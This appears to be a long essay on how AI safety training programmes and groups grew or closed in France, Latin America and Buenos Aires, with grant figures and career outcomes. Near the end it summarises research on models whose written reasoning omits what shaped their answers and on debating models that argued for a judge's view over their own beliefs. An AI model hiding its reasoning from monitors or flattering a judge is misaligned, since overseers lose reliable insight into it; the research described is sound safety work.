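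### Britain as a comparison

If language and contacts were the main obstacles, a British camp should attract more applicants per head than a French one, and its graduates should find jobs more easily. Britain is a convenient comparison because the same organisation ran the same course there with similar funding. Open Philanthropy's grant provided about £41,000 for each of the two British camps and €53,000 for the German one.

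The British camps also drew many people from elsewhere in Europe. *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report* describes meeting people from all over Europe at the September 2024 camp. The German camp that month was just as mixed. *ML4Good Germany Camp 2024* mentions 25 participants, mostly from across Europe. Comparing the two camps would therefore show more about their venues than about Britain and Germany.

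A useful comparison would need to group applicants by country of residence. Neither Oliveira's interview nor the camp announcements break down applications, nationalities or later careers by camp. ML4Good should have much of this information, since applicants state their country of residence on its *Autumn '26 Re-application* form and participants agree to complete surveys after the camp. If British residents applied at, say, three times the French rate, the language and network explanation would look much stronger.

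Figures from AI Safety Collab, a free online course, offer a very rough substitute. The course began as a German programme and had become worldwide by 2025, when AIS Collab Germany reported 234 participants. London had 32, more than Paris (15) and Berlin (12) combined, and Budapest had five. But London is much bigger than Berlin or Budapest, and it had about 3.6 participants per million residents, compared with 3.2 in Berlin and 2.9 in Budapest. Two more participants would have put Budapest ahead.

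On these numbers, an English-speaking capital had little advantage, even though much of the field's literature is in English. The course found participants mainly through established local groups, which both London and Budapest had. A local group may matter more than the local language, at least among city dwellers who read English well. But some participants were probably foreigners, and the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion.

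### What came afterwards in France

The university course began at the same time as the camps and reached students in more selective programmes. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who designed the ML4Good curriculum, taught the course at ENS and in the MVA master's programme, which EffiSciences calls the most prestigious AI degree in France. EffiSciences judged the course an inefficient way to recruit, partly because many of the best students wanted an internship in France and could find none in AI safety.

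This is some of the clearest evidence that a lack of local jobs explains why so few researchers came from non-English-speaking countries. These students had an accredited course, an expert teacher and a place at an elite university, so neither poor teaching nor ignorance of the field can have stopped them. EffiSciences told other organisers to concentrate on a few exceptional people, because internships and doctoral places were so scarce that only those people were likely to get one. It also planned its own internships, and had one research intern by June 2023.

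CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, opened in March 2024 and provided some of the missing jobs, with eight employees by the end of that year. Its staff built a test of safeguards meant to catch dangerous requests to language models, advised the French government and contributed to the code of practice for the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. CeSIA's donors included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the German charity Effektiv Spenden, so Open Philanthropy was not the only funder of French AI safety work.

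CeSIA has not grown since. Segerie's CV (2026) describes a team of seven. However, it is working for the European Union's AI Office until 2028, as part of a consortium assessing the risk that AI systems manipulate people. There are other jobs in France. SaferAI, where Siméon Campos went after co-founding EffiSciences, has hired ML4Good alumni. Still, seven or eight posts are very few compared with the 700 students EffiSciences reached in its first year.

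Segerie also writes that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good, and that alumni work at the AI Office, MATS and the French AI company Mistral. According to his CV, there have been more than 20 camps, which would mean over 400 participants. Even 200 new careers would be half of that number, a higher share than the 44 per cent whom EffiSciences had counted as highly involved under a much looser definition. Some of the professionals may have come through CeSIA's courses instead. Without a list of who did what, a funder can't work out how many careers the camps changed, although the named employers show that some alumni found relevant jobs.

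In 2023 EffiSciences noted that AI ethics was already respectable in French universities while AI safety was not, and it hoped to win the same approval for the most scientific parts of safety research. CeSIA later preferred to show officials and the public real failures of AI systems and to avoid more theoretical arguments, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. It also advised French YouTubers, and one of the resulting French-language videos about AI risks got three million views in a month. That is some evidence against outright cultural rejection of AI safety, but watching a video takes much less commitment than changing career.

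### Groups in other European countries

In Switzerland, organised activity came before the large grants. By February 2023, participants in the first French camp had started a group in Lausanne and run a camp, seven months before the summer camp that Open Philanthropy seems to have intended its money for. The French had supplied the course the Lausanne group needed to copy and the people willing to organise it. This supports a version of the supply-side explanation in which experienced organisers are scarcer than money.

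Germany is a less clear case because local organisers and the American funder, Open Philanthropy, started at almost the same time. Applications for the first camp closed on 30 June 2023, the same month Open Philanthropy first gave its support. That winter, 118 people applied for AIS Collab Germany's online course and 63 attended at least once. The next round, in summer 2024, had 83 applicants, but 60 took part and completions rose from 30 to 38.

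The fall in applications could mean that the first round had used up much of the existing interest, but there are more ordinary explanations. Only nine people led discussion groups in the summer, compared with 16 in the winter, and the organisers may have advertised less. The 372 applications in 2025 are not evidence of a recovery in Germany, because by then the course was open to the whole world and only 12 participants were in Berlin.

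AIS Collab Germany also asked participants whether they would have engaged with AI safety without the course. About half of the roughly 18 people who replied in the first round said no, as did two of the roughly eight who replied in the second.

The local group AI Safety Hungary has run several rounds of an eight-week course through AI Safety Collab, and a 12-week course in Gothenburg, Sweden, tested the French textbook before it had a name. Prague was further ahead than either, with two research groups at work by 2022, three years before ML4Good's Central European camp in June 2025. The camp therefore did not start AI safety work in Prague, but a city with existing research groups may be a better place for the camp's graduates to find work.

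The effective altruism group at Aalto University in Finland ran its own summer bootcamp. *ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection* reports that many members were interested in AI safety but most seemed to lack the skills that the field's very competitive employers wanted. The organisers would have considered the camp a success if a single participant had started work in AI safety within 12 to 18 months. This modest target suggests that Finland was short of training and jobs rather than interest.

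### European law, universities and London

Other changes could account for some of the growth, including the AI Act, which created demand for people who understand advanced AI. The AI Office opened too late for its jobs to explain the first French camps, but those jobs may well explain why ML4Good added a governance camp in 2025 and why some of its alumni now work for the European Commission.

Other programmes were preparing people for the same jobs. Longterm Wiki's *8-month programme helping ambitious graduates to launch EU policy careers* lists $69,000 in July 2022 for an EU technology policy fellowship with about ten trainees, and $461,000 in January 2025 for the fellowship and its organiser's running costs. If an ML4Good graduate also did the fellowship and then joined the Commission, both programmes could count that career as their own result, though the AI Act would have created the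 post without either of them.

In February 2025 the French government also announced INESIA, a public institute to evaluate AI systems and their security. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) explains that INESIA brings together existing national bodies. It may therefore not have created many new posts.

Strong universities don't explain the timing well, since ENS was just as good in 2015, but they may better explain the geography. Paris, Lausanne, Gothenburg and Espoo, where Aalto is based, all have leading technical universities, and a camp where participants build a neural network needs students who can program. A bootcamp copied from France might achieve much less in a country with fewer such students.

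London was just as close before 2022, but its AI safety community has grown a great deal since. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records a $1.6 million grant to one research centre there in March 2025, more than all the ML4Good camp grants above combined. ML4Good alumni have gone to the British government's AI safety institute and to MATS, which has a London base. London's growth may have created more opportunities for a student in Lyon than anything that opened in France, provided the student could get a visa.

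## Brazil and Mexico: programmes that opened in the early 2020s and later closed

Two of Latin America's best-known AI safety programmes closed while ML4Good was adding camps. Condor Camp recruited Brazilian university students, and the AI Futures Fellowship brought early-career researchers to the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university in Mexico City. The 2026 survey of the region by a Brazilian researcher lists both as closed.

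The closures could test the supply-side explanation. If a lack of programmes had kept Latin Americans out of the field, fewer should have entered it after the programmes closed. But low interest may have caused the closures rather than resulted from them. Neither team seems to have published its reasons for stopping. A simple lack of money is probably not the reason, because both teams received their large grants after FTX collapsed in late 2022. The effects of FTX's collapse are easier to interpret, because it was unrelated to students' interest in AI in São Paulo or Mexico City.

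### The FTX collapse in Mexico City

On 1 November 2022, effective altruists opened a three-month residency in Mexico City. The announcement, *Mexico EA Fellowship*, offered free rooms and office space to about 35 people at a time, from Latin America and elsewhere. In return, fellows would spend four to eight hours a month on things like university talks and camps for students. The FTX Future Fund financed the residency through a scheme in which outside advisers chose the grants, and FTX went bankrupt ten days after it opened.

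The residency stayed open, but its organisers cancelled all the community activities they had planned in the city. One of them explained in a comment under *Reflecting on the EA Mexico Residency Fellowship* that they did this because effective altruists were cancelling outreach in much of the world after the scandal. Mexican students therefore lost the part of the programme meant for them, even though the organisers still had enough money to house and feed their guests.

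The residency cost about $333,000, or $3,261 for each of roughly 100 participants. One participant complained of having little contact with Mexican members, and calculated that the same sum would have paid eight full-time organisers in Latin America for a year. The residency's organiser replied that the comparison was unfair because donors had money for both when they made the grant. That was probably true in the summer of 2022, but no longer true by the time the residency ended.

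FTX's collapse is therefore a messy natural experiment. It took away funding and damaged the reputation of the field's main backers in the same week, and OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month. If activity fell that winter, either the lost funding or the scandal could have caused the drop, while ChatGPT probably increased activity.

### Why the projects did not all come back

Renan Araujo, a Brazilian lawyer who co-founded Condor Camp, wrote an account of this period in mid-2023. He drew on his own work in Brazil and on conversations with dozens of organisers in low- and middle-income countries, and he divided the previous year or so into three phases.

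The field was growing until November 2022. Donors saw most projects in poorer countries as experiments and were willing to fund them, and enthusiastic generalists could start one without knowing much about AI. A crisis followed and lasted until March 2023. FTX's money disappeared, the remaining funders became slower and more cautious, and separate scandals over racism and sexual harassment hurt the effective altruism movement further. Many projects slowed down, paused or closed. From March 2023, public attention grew quickly and Open Philanthropy resumed its grants, although money was still scarcer than before the crash.

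Araujo thought the instability did more damage in poorer countries because young people there more often help pay their family's bills. Many also believe they will get only a few chances at a good career, so they are reluctant to use one on a project that may not exist in six months. Some projects received money a few months after the crash, but by then the people who were supposed to run them had moved on or no longer wanted the strain.

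A graduate in Recife who gives part of her income to her parents might not be able to wait for a late grant. If the funder postpones its decision from December to April, she might take a job at a bank in January and no longer be available when the money arrives. A graduate in Oxford with some savings might wait.

If Araujo is right, the simplest supply-side prediction needs changing. Activity should fall quickly when funding stops, as it did, but new funding won't fully restore it, because organisers who leave take their contacts and experience with them. So a modest grant that arrives on time may do more good than a larger one that arrives late.

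These projects slowed partly for lack of money and partly by choice. During the crisis, Araujo himself had written a memo arguing that the field should slow its expansion around the world, because a clumsy first attempt could put professors and officials off for years. Other organisers gave similar warnings. Araujo thought that a few groups, particularly in India, had used the pause well to study and plan.

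The recovery is just as hard to attribute to money, because discussing extreme risks became far more acceptable just as grants were returning. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Araujo is also only one observer, and he warned that he was grouping together very different countries, but he experienced the crisis first-hand in a project that survived it.

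### Condor Camp

Condor Camp began in about 2022 as a residential programme on existential risks, meaning human extinction or similarly permanent catastrophes. Its large grants came after the crash. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* lists $301,197 in June 2023, and Longterm Wiki's *Condor Camp* lists a further $652,465 in January 2024.

The third camp, held in Mexico City in February 2024, focused mainly on AI safety. FGV's *Condor Camp*, a news item from the Brazilian university Fundação Getulio Vargas, reports that seven of the 17 places for Brazilians went to students at the university's own school of applied mathematics. All seven already held scholarships from the university's centre for mathematics and science. The school is selective, and its students already had better prospects than most Brazilians.

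The organisers don't seem to have published applicant numbers, which would show how many others wanted to come. In a 2024 funding appeal, however, Condor Camp reported that 4 per cent of its alumni were in AI safety positions, 23 per cent had done some research in the field and 25 per cent were helping to build its community. Its examples of positions were a research assistant at GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy, and a fellow at SPAR, a part-time research programme. If those two people made up the whole 4 per cent, the figures cover about 50 alumni, of whom 11 or 12 had done research.

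EffiSciences counted 44 per cent of its first French trainees as highly involved, using a loose definition. Condor's researchers and community builders add up to 48 per cent, or less if some people did both. On this rough comparison, Brazilian graduates stayed involved about as often as French ones, as the supply-side explanation predicts. But 30 per cent of Condor's alumni didn't answer its follow-up survey, and those who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

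Condor also asked alumni of its latest camp whether they would have achieved similar things without it, and 82 per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely. One of the risks Araujo listed in 2023, however, was that field-building in poorer countries would change little, because the most talented people would get international opportunities anyway. That is a reasonable worry, given how many participants came from FGV.

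In November 2024 the group ran a camp for 24 people in South Africa. By then two students in Rio had started a class on interpretability at FGV, but the group was looking to work outside Brazil. It had committed $50,000 of its own money to the camp, which cost about $61,000 in the end, well under budget. One of the group's staff had left to work on other projects, so local partners did more of the organising.

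These facts suggest that Condor had not run out of money by the end of 2024. It may have failed to get another large grant after that, lost more staff, or decided that its effort would do more good elsewhere. Its closure doesn't prove that Brazilians weren't interested or that funders abandoned them.

Organisers of the South African camp asked participants before and after what stood between them and a career in AI safety. The number who named a lack of knowledge fell from 15 to eight, and fewer people were unsure about career paths. The number who worried about funding rose from five to ten. The camp may have taught people what the work involved, including how few employers would pay for it. Eight participants later applied for fellowships and other entry-level positions, and two got beyond the early stages.

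### The ITAM fellowship

Ángela Aristizábal and Jaime Andrés Fernández, both from Colombia, set up the AI Futures Fellowship. *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (Aristizabal and Fernandez, 2023) invited students and early-career researchers from anywhere in the world to spend January and February 2024 in Mexico City. Each fellow would work on a project with a mentor, who received $1,000. Applicants did not need experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy gave $390,155 for what it called a "global research program" hosted by ITAM.

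In February 2024 the fellowship's organisers asked whether other groups would like to share their office, which had space for about 17 people, so that they could keep it for future rounds. *Coworking space in Mexico City* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2024), the post making the offer, started an argument with Mexican effective altruists. The critics objected to the price and to the neighbourhood, Condesa, where foreigners working remotely have helped to push up rents. They also pointed to public complaints that Mexicans were treated badly in the building. Aristizábal answered that she knew of no such incidents during the fellowship, that most of her colleagues at ITAM were Mexican and that the office saved her from hiring another member of staff.

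One critic wrote in Spanish that local members had proposed a similar workspace a year earlier and been turned down. The acquaintances she asked at ITAM had never heard of the fellowship. She wanted to know whether Mexico was more than a venue. Aristizábal had already said that the fellowship was a university programme about AI and was not meant to build an effective altruism community in Mexico, though it did aim to bring a wider range of people into AI work.

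The organisers later withdrew the office proposal, saying their plans were "changing quickly". This is the closest thing to a public explanation of why the fellowship ended, and it could refer to money, new jobs or a disagreement with the university.

Even a full explanation of the closure would be weak evidence of how interested Mexicans are in AI safety. A fellowship in Mexico City that recruits worldwide is better evidence of where foreign researchers like to spend time. It could fill its places without any Mexicans, and it could close without reducing the number of Mexicans in the field.

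### Objections to the framing and the funders

Before 2023, organisers in Latin America usually presented AI safety as part of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Araujo thought many of them felt uneasy talking about future generations in countries where poverty was so visible. He had sometimes softened the message too, by presenting AI among more familiar causes. He found it more natural to start from COVID-19, an unlikely event that had shut schools, overwhelmed hospitals and damaged the economy.

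Academics raised a harsher objection during the crisis. Araujo had heard of professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico warning newcomers, including Condor participants, that the work lacked rigour and resembled a doomsday cult. He believed this put some people off. His evidence is anecdotal, but in a country with no established researchers in the field, a student has nobody to ask for a second opinion, so one sceptical professor may be enough to deter them.

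Gebru and Torres's argument that talk of extinction crowds out attention to present harms depends on whether the two causes compete. In Latin America they don't seem to have competed much for money, since the American grants came from a budget for global catastrophes and would probably not have gone to a Brazilian project on biased algorithms. Concern about extinction hasn't displaced present harms in legislation either. According to the 2026 survey, AI laws and bills in Brazil, Chile, Peru, Mexico and Colombia all follow the European Union's approach to harms from systems in use, and none contains a provision on loss of control.

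Competition for people is more plausible. A young Mexican worried about AI could already join a respected local tradition of criticism. Paola Ricaurte, a professor at Tec de Monterrey, helped write the *AI Decolonial Manyfesto*, a text on Western bias in AI, in 2020, two years before the residency opened. Someone who chose to work in that tradition rather than attend a camp on existential risk would be showing a preference that funding another camp might not change.

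The survey also reports distrust of the money itself. The region may depend on Open Philanthropy even more than the survey suggests. It estimates that the funder spent roughly $800,000 on AI safety programmes there. The two Condor grants and the ITAM grant alone total $1.34 million, although some of that paid for work outside Latin America. Open Philanthropy lists another $110,000 under *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* for AI policy work in the European Union and Latin America. National science agencies in Brazil, Argentina, Chile and Mexico pay for AI research, but the survey found none with a budget specifically for safety.

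The dispute in Mexico City gives some idea of what this distrust involves. The critics, mostly effective altruists themselves, wanted a say in how foreigners spent money in their city. They didn't argue that AI was harmless or that worrying about extinction was silly. Their objection was in a sense cultural, but organisers could meet it by giving local people control of the budget, without changing the syllabus.

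However, Araujo reports that attitudes changed within months. By mid-2023 Brazilians were far more willing to discuss even the strangest-sounding risks, and the national news had covered the risk of extinction from AI after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke out. Condor Camp responded by concentrating more on AI safety. If the cultural explanation were right, one would expect organisers to have moved towards local problems instead, to keep their audience.

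Other events in Brazil fit his account. *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology* describes a hackathon held in December 2023 in Ribeirão Preto, in the interior of São Paulo state, that openly promoted effective altruism. It attracted 30 students but produced only three finished projects. In June 2024 about 220 people attended a one-day conference in São Paulo, according to *AEBr 2024 Summit Retrospective*, and 62 per cent were new to the movement. The conference cost $45 a head. The movement could therefore still attract Brazilians 19 months after its most famous donor went bankrupt, though spending a Saturday at a conference is a much smaller commitment than choosing a career.

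People's willingness to listen also hasn't changed the wider debate much. According to the survey, discussion of existential risk in the region was still only beginning three years after Araujo wrote.

### People and groups that remained

Some Condor alumni are still visible in the field. LANAIS, a Latin American AI safety network, lists João Lucas Duim and Juan Belieni on its board. Duim had attended an early camp and returned to the third as a mentor. Fredson Aguiar, who also took part in the third camp, won a place at the 2025 Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where young researchers meet leading mathematicians and computer scientists. He told FGV that experiences such as Condor Camp had helped, although his interests are in AI and machine learning generally. These three had roles or achievements that others wrote about, so they may not be typical of Condor's alumni. Condor last published a follow-up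 of its Brazilian alumni in 2024, so nobody outside the organisation can say how many of the other 50 or so stayed in the field after it closed.

Araujo now works for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The survey includes him in an admittedly incomplete list of five Latin Americans who work on these questions at institutions abroad. In 2023 he had met people who left poorer countries for safety fellowships and ended up making AI systems more capable at the big laboratories instead of working on safety.

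The people who stayed have few places to work, since Latin America has strong machine-learning groups but still no permanent laboratory for technical safety. The oldest organisation on the survey's map dates from 2022, so few people in the region have been in the field long enough to supervise others. These shortages may explain why closing a camp did so much damage. If a London fellowship closes, its graduates still have employers and former mentors nearby, but in Brazil the camp itself provided much of that network.

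New groups have nevertheless appeared. AI Safety Brazil covers risks from bias to catastrophe, and AI Safety México ran hackathon sites in Mérida and Guadalajara in 2026. A student group in Buenos Aires kept growing while both better-known programmes closed, though it had no better access to senior researchers than the Brazilians did.

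## Buenos Aires: which came first, the community or the money?

Eitan Sprejer, a physicist, and Luca De Leo, a former computer science student, started the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) at the University of Buenos Aires in 2024. The student group kept growing, and according to *Latin America in Search of Its Stake in AI Safety*, it is now probably the largest AI safety community in the region. Volunteers were already running it when Open Philanthropy made its main grant for AI safety research at the university, so the grant can't have created the interest, but it may have helped turn it into research and jobs.

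### Before 2024

People in Buenos Aires were meeting to discuss related ideas a decade earlier. *Fifth Buenos Aires LessWrong meetup* (Pablo, 2014) advertised an introduction to effective altruism for local readers of LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate about AI risk. Effective Altruism Argentina tries to hold a meetup every other week, mostly in Buenos Aires. These meetings don't seem to have produced an AI safety group, and after BAISH's first semester Sprejer wrote that Argentina had "almost no community built".

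BAISH's *Our Team* dates De Leo's involvement in AI safety to 2016. After he dropped out of a master's degree, the Long-Term Future Fund and a second scheme, ACX+, paid him to retrain. He also had career coaching from 80,000 Hours, went to an international effective altruism conference and did an internship at Nonlinear, an AI safety organisation. BAISH doesn't date the retraining grants, but they probably came before the group existed. If so, foreign donors paid to retrain one of the founders before Buenos Aires had an organisation to fund.

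### Starting a group at the university

De Leo described the group's first months in a comment on a guide for university organisers that Covarrubias and a co-author published in October 2024. A faculty member liked the idea, sent emails vouching for the group and came to most of its sessions. The founders also presented a safety paper at an AI paper club and handed out flyers in AI classes, with moderate success. Most participants did the reading, but almost nobody did the exercises.

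At first the founders played down catastrophic risks and advertised a course on how AI might change society. Participants then came across the more alarming arguments in the reading. One regular, a physics professor, had come to learn how to reduce bias in her research and found the subject much wider than she expected. This fits the version of the cultural explanation in which people come if organisers start from familiar concerns. But the founders didn't try a blunter advertisement, so nobody knows whether one would have attracted fewer people.

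BAISH changed the framing more than the language. It asks applicants to its introductory course for "a good level of English", which rules out some students before they apply. Another organiser, Boske, offered a free course in the city from March to June 2025. *Safe AI Buenos Aires Course Spring 2025* (Boske, 2025) promised support in other languages and used material from BlueDot Impact and the French textbook. So within about a year, two organisers had thought a course worth running. If Boske published attendance figures, they would show whether language support brought in people whom BAISH had missed.

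### Small grants and one larger one

BAISH's first outside money probably came from Open Philanthropy's fund for organisers of university groups. Open Philanthropy handed this work to Kairos, a smaller organisation, in July 2025 (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025, *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*), so BAISH most likely got the money in its first year or so. It may have come within the first few months, in which case the volunteers worked without a budget only briefly.

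The table combines the grants that BAISH listed in a funding appeal in mid-2026 with the larger one for research at the university.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $12,500 | University group | By mid-2025 |
| Open Philanthropy | $77,000 | AISAR scholarships | About March 2025 |
| Kairos | $6,000 | Student organisers | After July 2025 |
| BlueDot Impact | $15,000 | In-person courses | By mid-2026 |
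| grantmaking.ai | $27,000 | BAISH | Mid-2026 |

Sprejer put Open Philanthropy's support for the group slightly higher, at more than $14,500. Either way, BAISH ran its courses and events for its first two years on about $35,000 and a lot of unpaid work. BlueDot's part of the money came quickly. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* describes an application that takes about 15 minutes and a decision in about five days. Such a scheme avoids much of the delay that, by Araujo's account, was why earlier projects lost their organisers.

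The $77,000 paid for AISAR (AI Safety Argentina), a six-month programme at the university's Institute of Computer Science. Established researchers at the university mentor students on safety projects, according to the funder's description, which Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina* reproduces. Six scholars took part in the second half of 2025, and BAISH expected 15 in the next round. The organisers don't seem to have published how many people applied, so the larger second round shows only that there was more money or more mentors.

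AISAR's organisers, Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martínez Suñé, both have doctorates in computer science from the university. Arcuschin moved into AI safety in 2024 through MATS, and Martínez Suñé won a fellowship that year at the London Initiative for Safe AI. They were fairly new to the field when they set up AISAR, but they could supervise a student's first paper and knew people abroad. Their online seminar in November 2025, advertised on a university mailing list, featured a specialist from ARIA, a British public research agency (Martinez Suñé, 2025, *Seminario AISAR*).

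The community therefore came before the main local grant, but after donors had spent money on several of the people who built it. Foreign programmes had trained both AISAR organisers, and foreign donors had paid De Leo to study. The Argentine case is good evidence that a city can start an AI safety group without a large grant, but much weaker evidence that a group would have appeared if nobody had ever funded AI safety training for Argentines.

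### How much the group has grown

BAISH appears to have grown from about 120 members to more than 250, but the figures don't form a consistent series. An undated version of its home page lists more than 120 members in total, along with one chat group of at least 190 and another of at least 140. Sprejer counted more than 150 people in the WhatsApp group in late 2025, of whom about 30 were active. The mid-2026 appeal gives a figure of more than 250. The 30 or so active members are a better guide to the size of the community, because joining a chat group takes only a few seconds.

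Attendance at events is more informative. BAISH reports that 50 to 80 people usually come to its monthly social events and that about half are newcomers. That would be 25 to 40 new people a month, or 150 to 240 in half a year. The WhatsApp group grew by only about 100 between late 2025 and mid-2026, so many newcomers probably came once and didn't join. Still, BAISH would not keep finding so many new people if it had exhausted local interest. Some newcomers may have no particular concern about AI risk and just want to meet others who work in technology.

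More than 80 people have taken a BAISH course or workshop. At that point BAISH had run eight groups through BlueDot's material and had taught four earlier courses, so a typical class had about seven people. Although 80 is a modest total for a metropolitan area of 16 million, it is fairly large for volunteers who began with flyers.

BAISH also says it helped 20 members get into outside fellowships and training programmes. The numbers it gives for each programme add up to 25, presumably because some people did more than one. Eight places were at ML4Good bootcamps, four at SPAR, four at MARS (a similar part-time research programme), and the rest at seven other programmes.

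The ML4Good figure is still eight, the number Sprejer reported in late 2025. ML4Good held camps in Colombia and Brazil that year, where he taught, but announced none in Latin America for 2026. Argentines may have stopped going because no camp was nearby, as the supply-side explanation predicts, or BAISH may have repeated an old figure.

If the roughly $35,000 in small grants produced all 20 placements, each cost about $1,700, a little less than the €2,000 EffiSciences spent per highly involved person in France. But BAISH's figure leaves out what the outside programmes spent on these people, and it holds only if none of them would have found a place on their own. ML4Good and SPAR accept applications from anyone, and a student who reads English well can find them online.

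BAISH published these numbers while asking for money, and it says it was "instrumental in placing" the five members who have full-time AI safety jobs. Those five include directors. De Leo had been in the field for about eight years when BAISH began, so the group can hardly take credit for his interest, although running it may have helped the directors find work. If two of the five are the founders, three other members have found full-time jobs in two years.

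### What the members have published

Several papers show that people in Buenos Aires were researching the field's main technical questions by 2025. The simplest to follow is *Mind the Performance Gap*, with Sprejer as first author. It tested feature steering, which controls a language model by changing its internal representations instead of its instructions. The researchers used a commercial tool, Auto Steer, on two sizes of the open model Llama and asked the models 171 questions from a standard multiple-choice test.

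Auto Steer changed the models' behaviour as intended, but it also made their answers less accurate and less coherent. Accuracy fell from 66 to 46 per cent for the smaller model and from 87 to 73 per cent for the larger one. This result is useful to anyone hoping to make a model safer by steering it, because few companies would accept so large a loss in performance.

*Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* concerns the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Overseers want to check this text for signs of bad behaviour, but it may leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions the hint when its answer changes. They learn little from this test if the answer stays the same. The paper therefore adds a second measure, whether the text lists every factor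 needed to solve the problem, and combines the two into one score. Sprejer was the second of five authors, and Arcuschin was the third.

In a third project, a larger team including Sprejer studied debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. Supporters hope a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Most earlier experiments used questions with known answers, so the team chose questions of opinion and measured what each model believed beforehand. It then told the models that the judge held the opposite view. The models tended to argue for the judge's view over their own. They were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but in side-by-side comparisons, arguments against their beliefs got higher quality ratings.

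This work probably did not come out of AISAR, because BAISH dates the reasoning and debate papers to October 2025, only a few months after the first AISAR scholars could have started. Sprejer was an AISAR scholar, but he worked on a different project there, about monitoring a model's personality. The early publications mostly show what volunteers could do with help from hackathons, foreign co-authors and FAIR, a research group at the university. AISAR's own results would mostly have appeared in 2026, too late for BAISH's list, which stops in November 2025.

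The list also depends heavily on two people. Sprejer or De Leo is an author of all three papers and all three hackathon projects on it. The only other item is a master's thesis, in which Joaquín Machulsky studied debate between systems that classify handwritten digits. The scholarships are partly meant to widen this group. A good test of the $77,000 would be how many of the first six scholars publish a second safety paper, particularly those who had not worked on AI safety before.

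### Where they work

BAISH names three employers of the members who found full-time jobs, none of them Argentine: Equistamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research. The appeal also lists ten positions that seem to belong to the group's team and advisers. Only one of these, a professorship at the University of Buenos Aires, is clearly with an Argentine employer. The others include Martínez Suñé's research post in Oxford and Arcuschin's post at Poseidon Research.

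Some of these people may have stayed in Argentina, since De Leo and Sprejer both give Buenos Aires as their location and work with organisations abroad. A headcount by organisation, such as McAleese's, would count an Argentine at Apart Research under Denmark and one at 80,000 Hours under Britain, even if both worked from Buenos Aires. Such a count could therefore include almost no researchers under Argentina even if the country had trained dozens.

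People who work remotely for foreign employers can do more for the local community than people who emigrate. Someone who works for a London charity from Buenos Aires can still teach a course there on Friday afternoon, but someone who moves to Oxford can at best supervise by video. Funders who want to know whether a local programme has worked should therefore ask where its graduates live, as well as who pays them. BAISH hasn't published that for the 20 people it helped to place.

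### Why Buenos Aires

The University of Buenos Aires is strong in mathematics and computing and charges Argentine undergraduates no tuition, so its students have the background for technical research without large debts to repay. But the University of São Paulo and Mexico's national university are also strong and cost students little or nothing, so these advantages can't fully explain why BAISH grew while Condor Camp and the ITAM fellowship closed.

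Low living costs also help. An Argentine former contractor at CERN, the European physics laboratory, asked for funding in Manifund's *Cash runway while I go through interviews/wait for OpenPhil's grant decision*. He had attended ML4Good and paid for his own studies for several months, and Arcuschin had already agreed to mentor him. He budgeted $1,500 a month to live in Buenos Aires, a third of it for rent, and needed $4,000, including a reserve, for two months. Without enough savings he would start applying for other jobs, so a few thousand dollars could decide whether someone in his position stays in the field.

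AISAR scholars get $600 a month for 20 hours a week, according to BAISH's *Our Programs*. That would cover only two fifths of his budget, so the scholarship suits students who live with their parents or have another job. Stipends for the first six scholars came to about $21,600. Stipends for 15 more would cost $54,000, bringing the total to $75,600, almost all of the $77,000, before any spending on computing or staff.

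The comparison with Brazil suggests that the size of a grant matters less than how a group spends it. Condor Camp received roughly seven times as much as BAISH and AISAR together, but it closed. A residential camp needs a new budget each time, whereas a weekly class in a university room can continue through a year with little funding. But BAISH's survival so far doesn't show that its model is more likely to last, because BAISH is only about two years old and Condor was still running camps at that age.

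BAISH also relies on its founders' generosity. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, the organiser of a hackathon site in Colombia calls it "a self-sustaining local pipeline" and hopes to build something similar. But by mid-2026, BAISH had 16 volunteers with limited time, and its directors were paying a part-time operations manager and several community managers with their own donations. The terms of its earlier grants did not allow spending on salaries.

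BAISH now says its main limits are experience and time. It asked for $27,000 to pay the equivalent of one and a half people for six months, at $3,000 a month each, or $45,000 to add someone to lead work on AI policy. The grant from grantmaking.ai was for the smaller sum. That round made its decisions by late July, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026). Volunteers had found interested people, but they could not give each one the hours of advice and supervision that a first research job often requires.

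## The June 2026 hackathon in 17 cities

An AI safety hackathon took place in 17 cities, including Buenos Aires, from 19 to 21 June 2026. Apart Research, the non-profit that organised it, uses weekend hackathons to find people who might do safety research, then mentors the most promising for several months. Teams working online or at sites in Latin America, Africa and Asia had 48 hours to write a four-to-eight-page research report, and they submitted 216.

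The hackathon is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison between these regions. ML4Good, Condor Camp and BAISH started in different years, taught different material and selected participants differently. At the hackathon, teams in Bogotá, Hanoi and Lusaka worked on the same weekend under the same basic rules, and Apart ranked all the reports together. News about AI that month reached every site, so it is unlikely to explain why one did better than another.

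Comparing the 17 cities can't show what the hackathon changed, because all of them hosted it. Like the bootcamps, it took place only where somebody was already willing to organise it.

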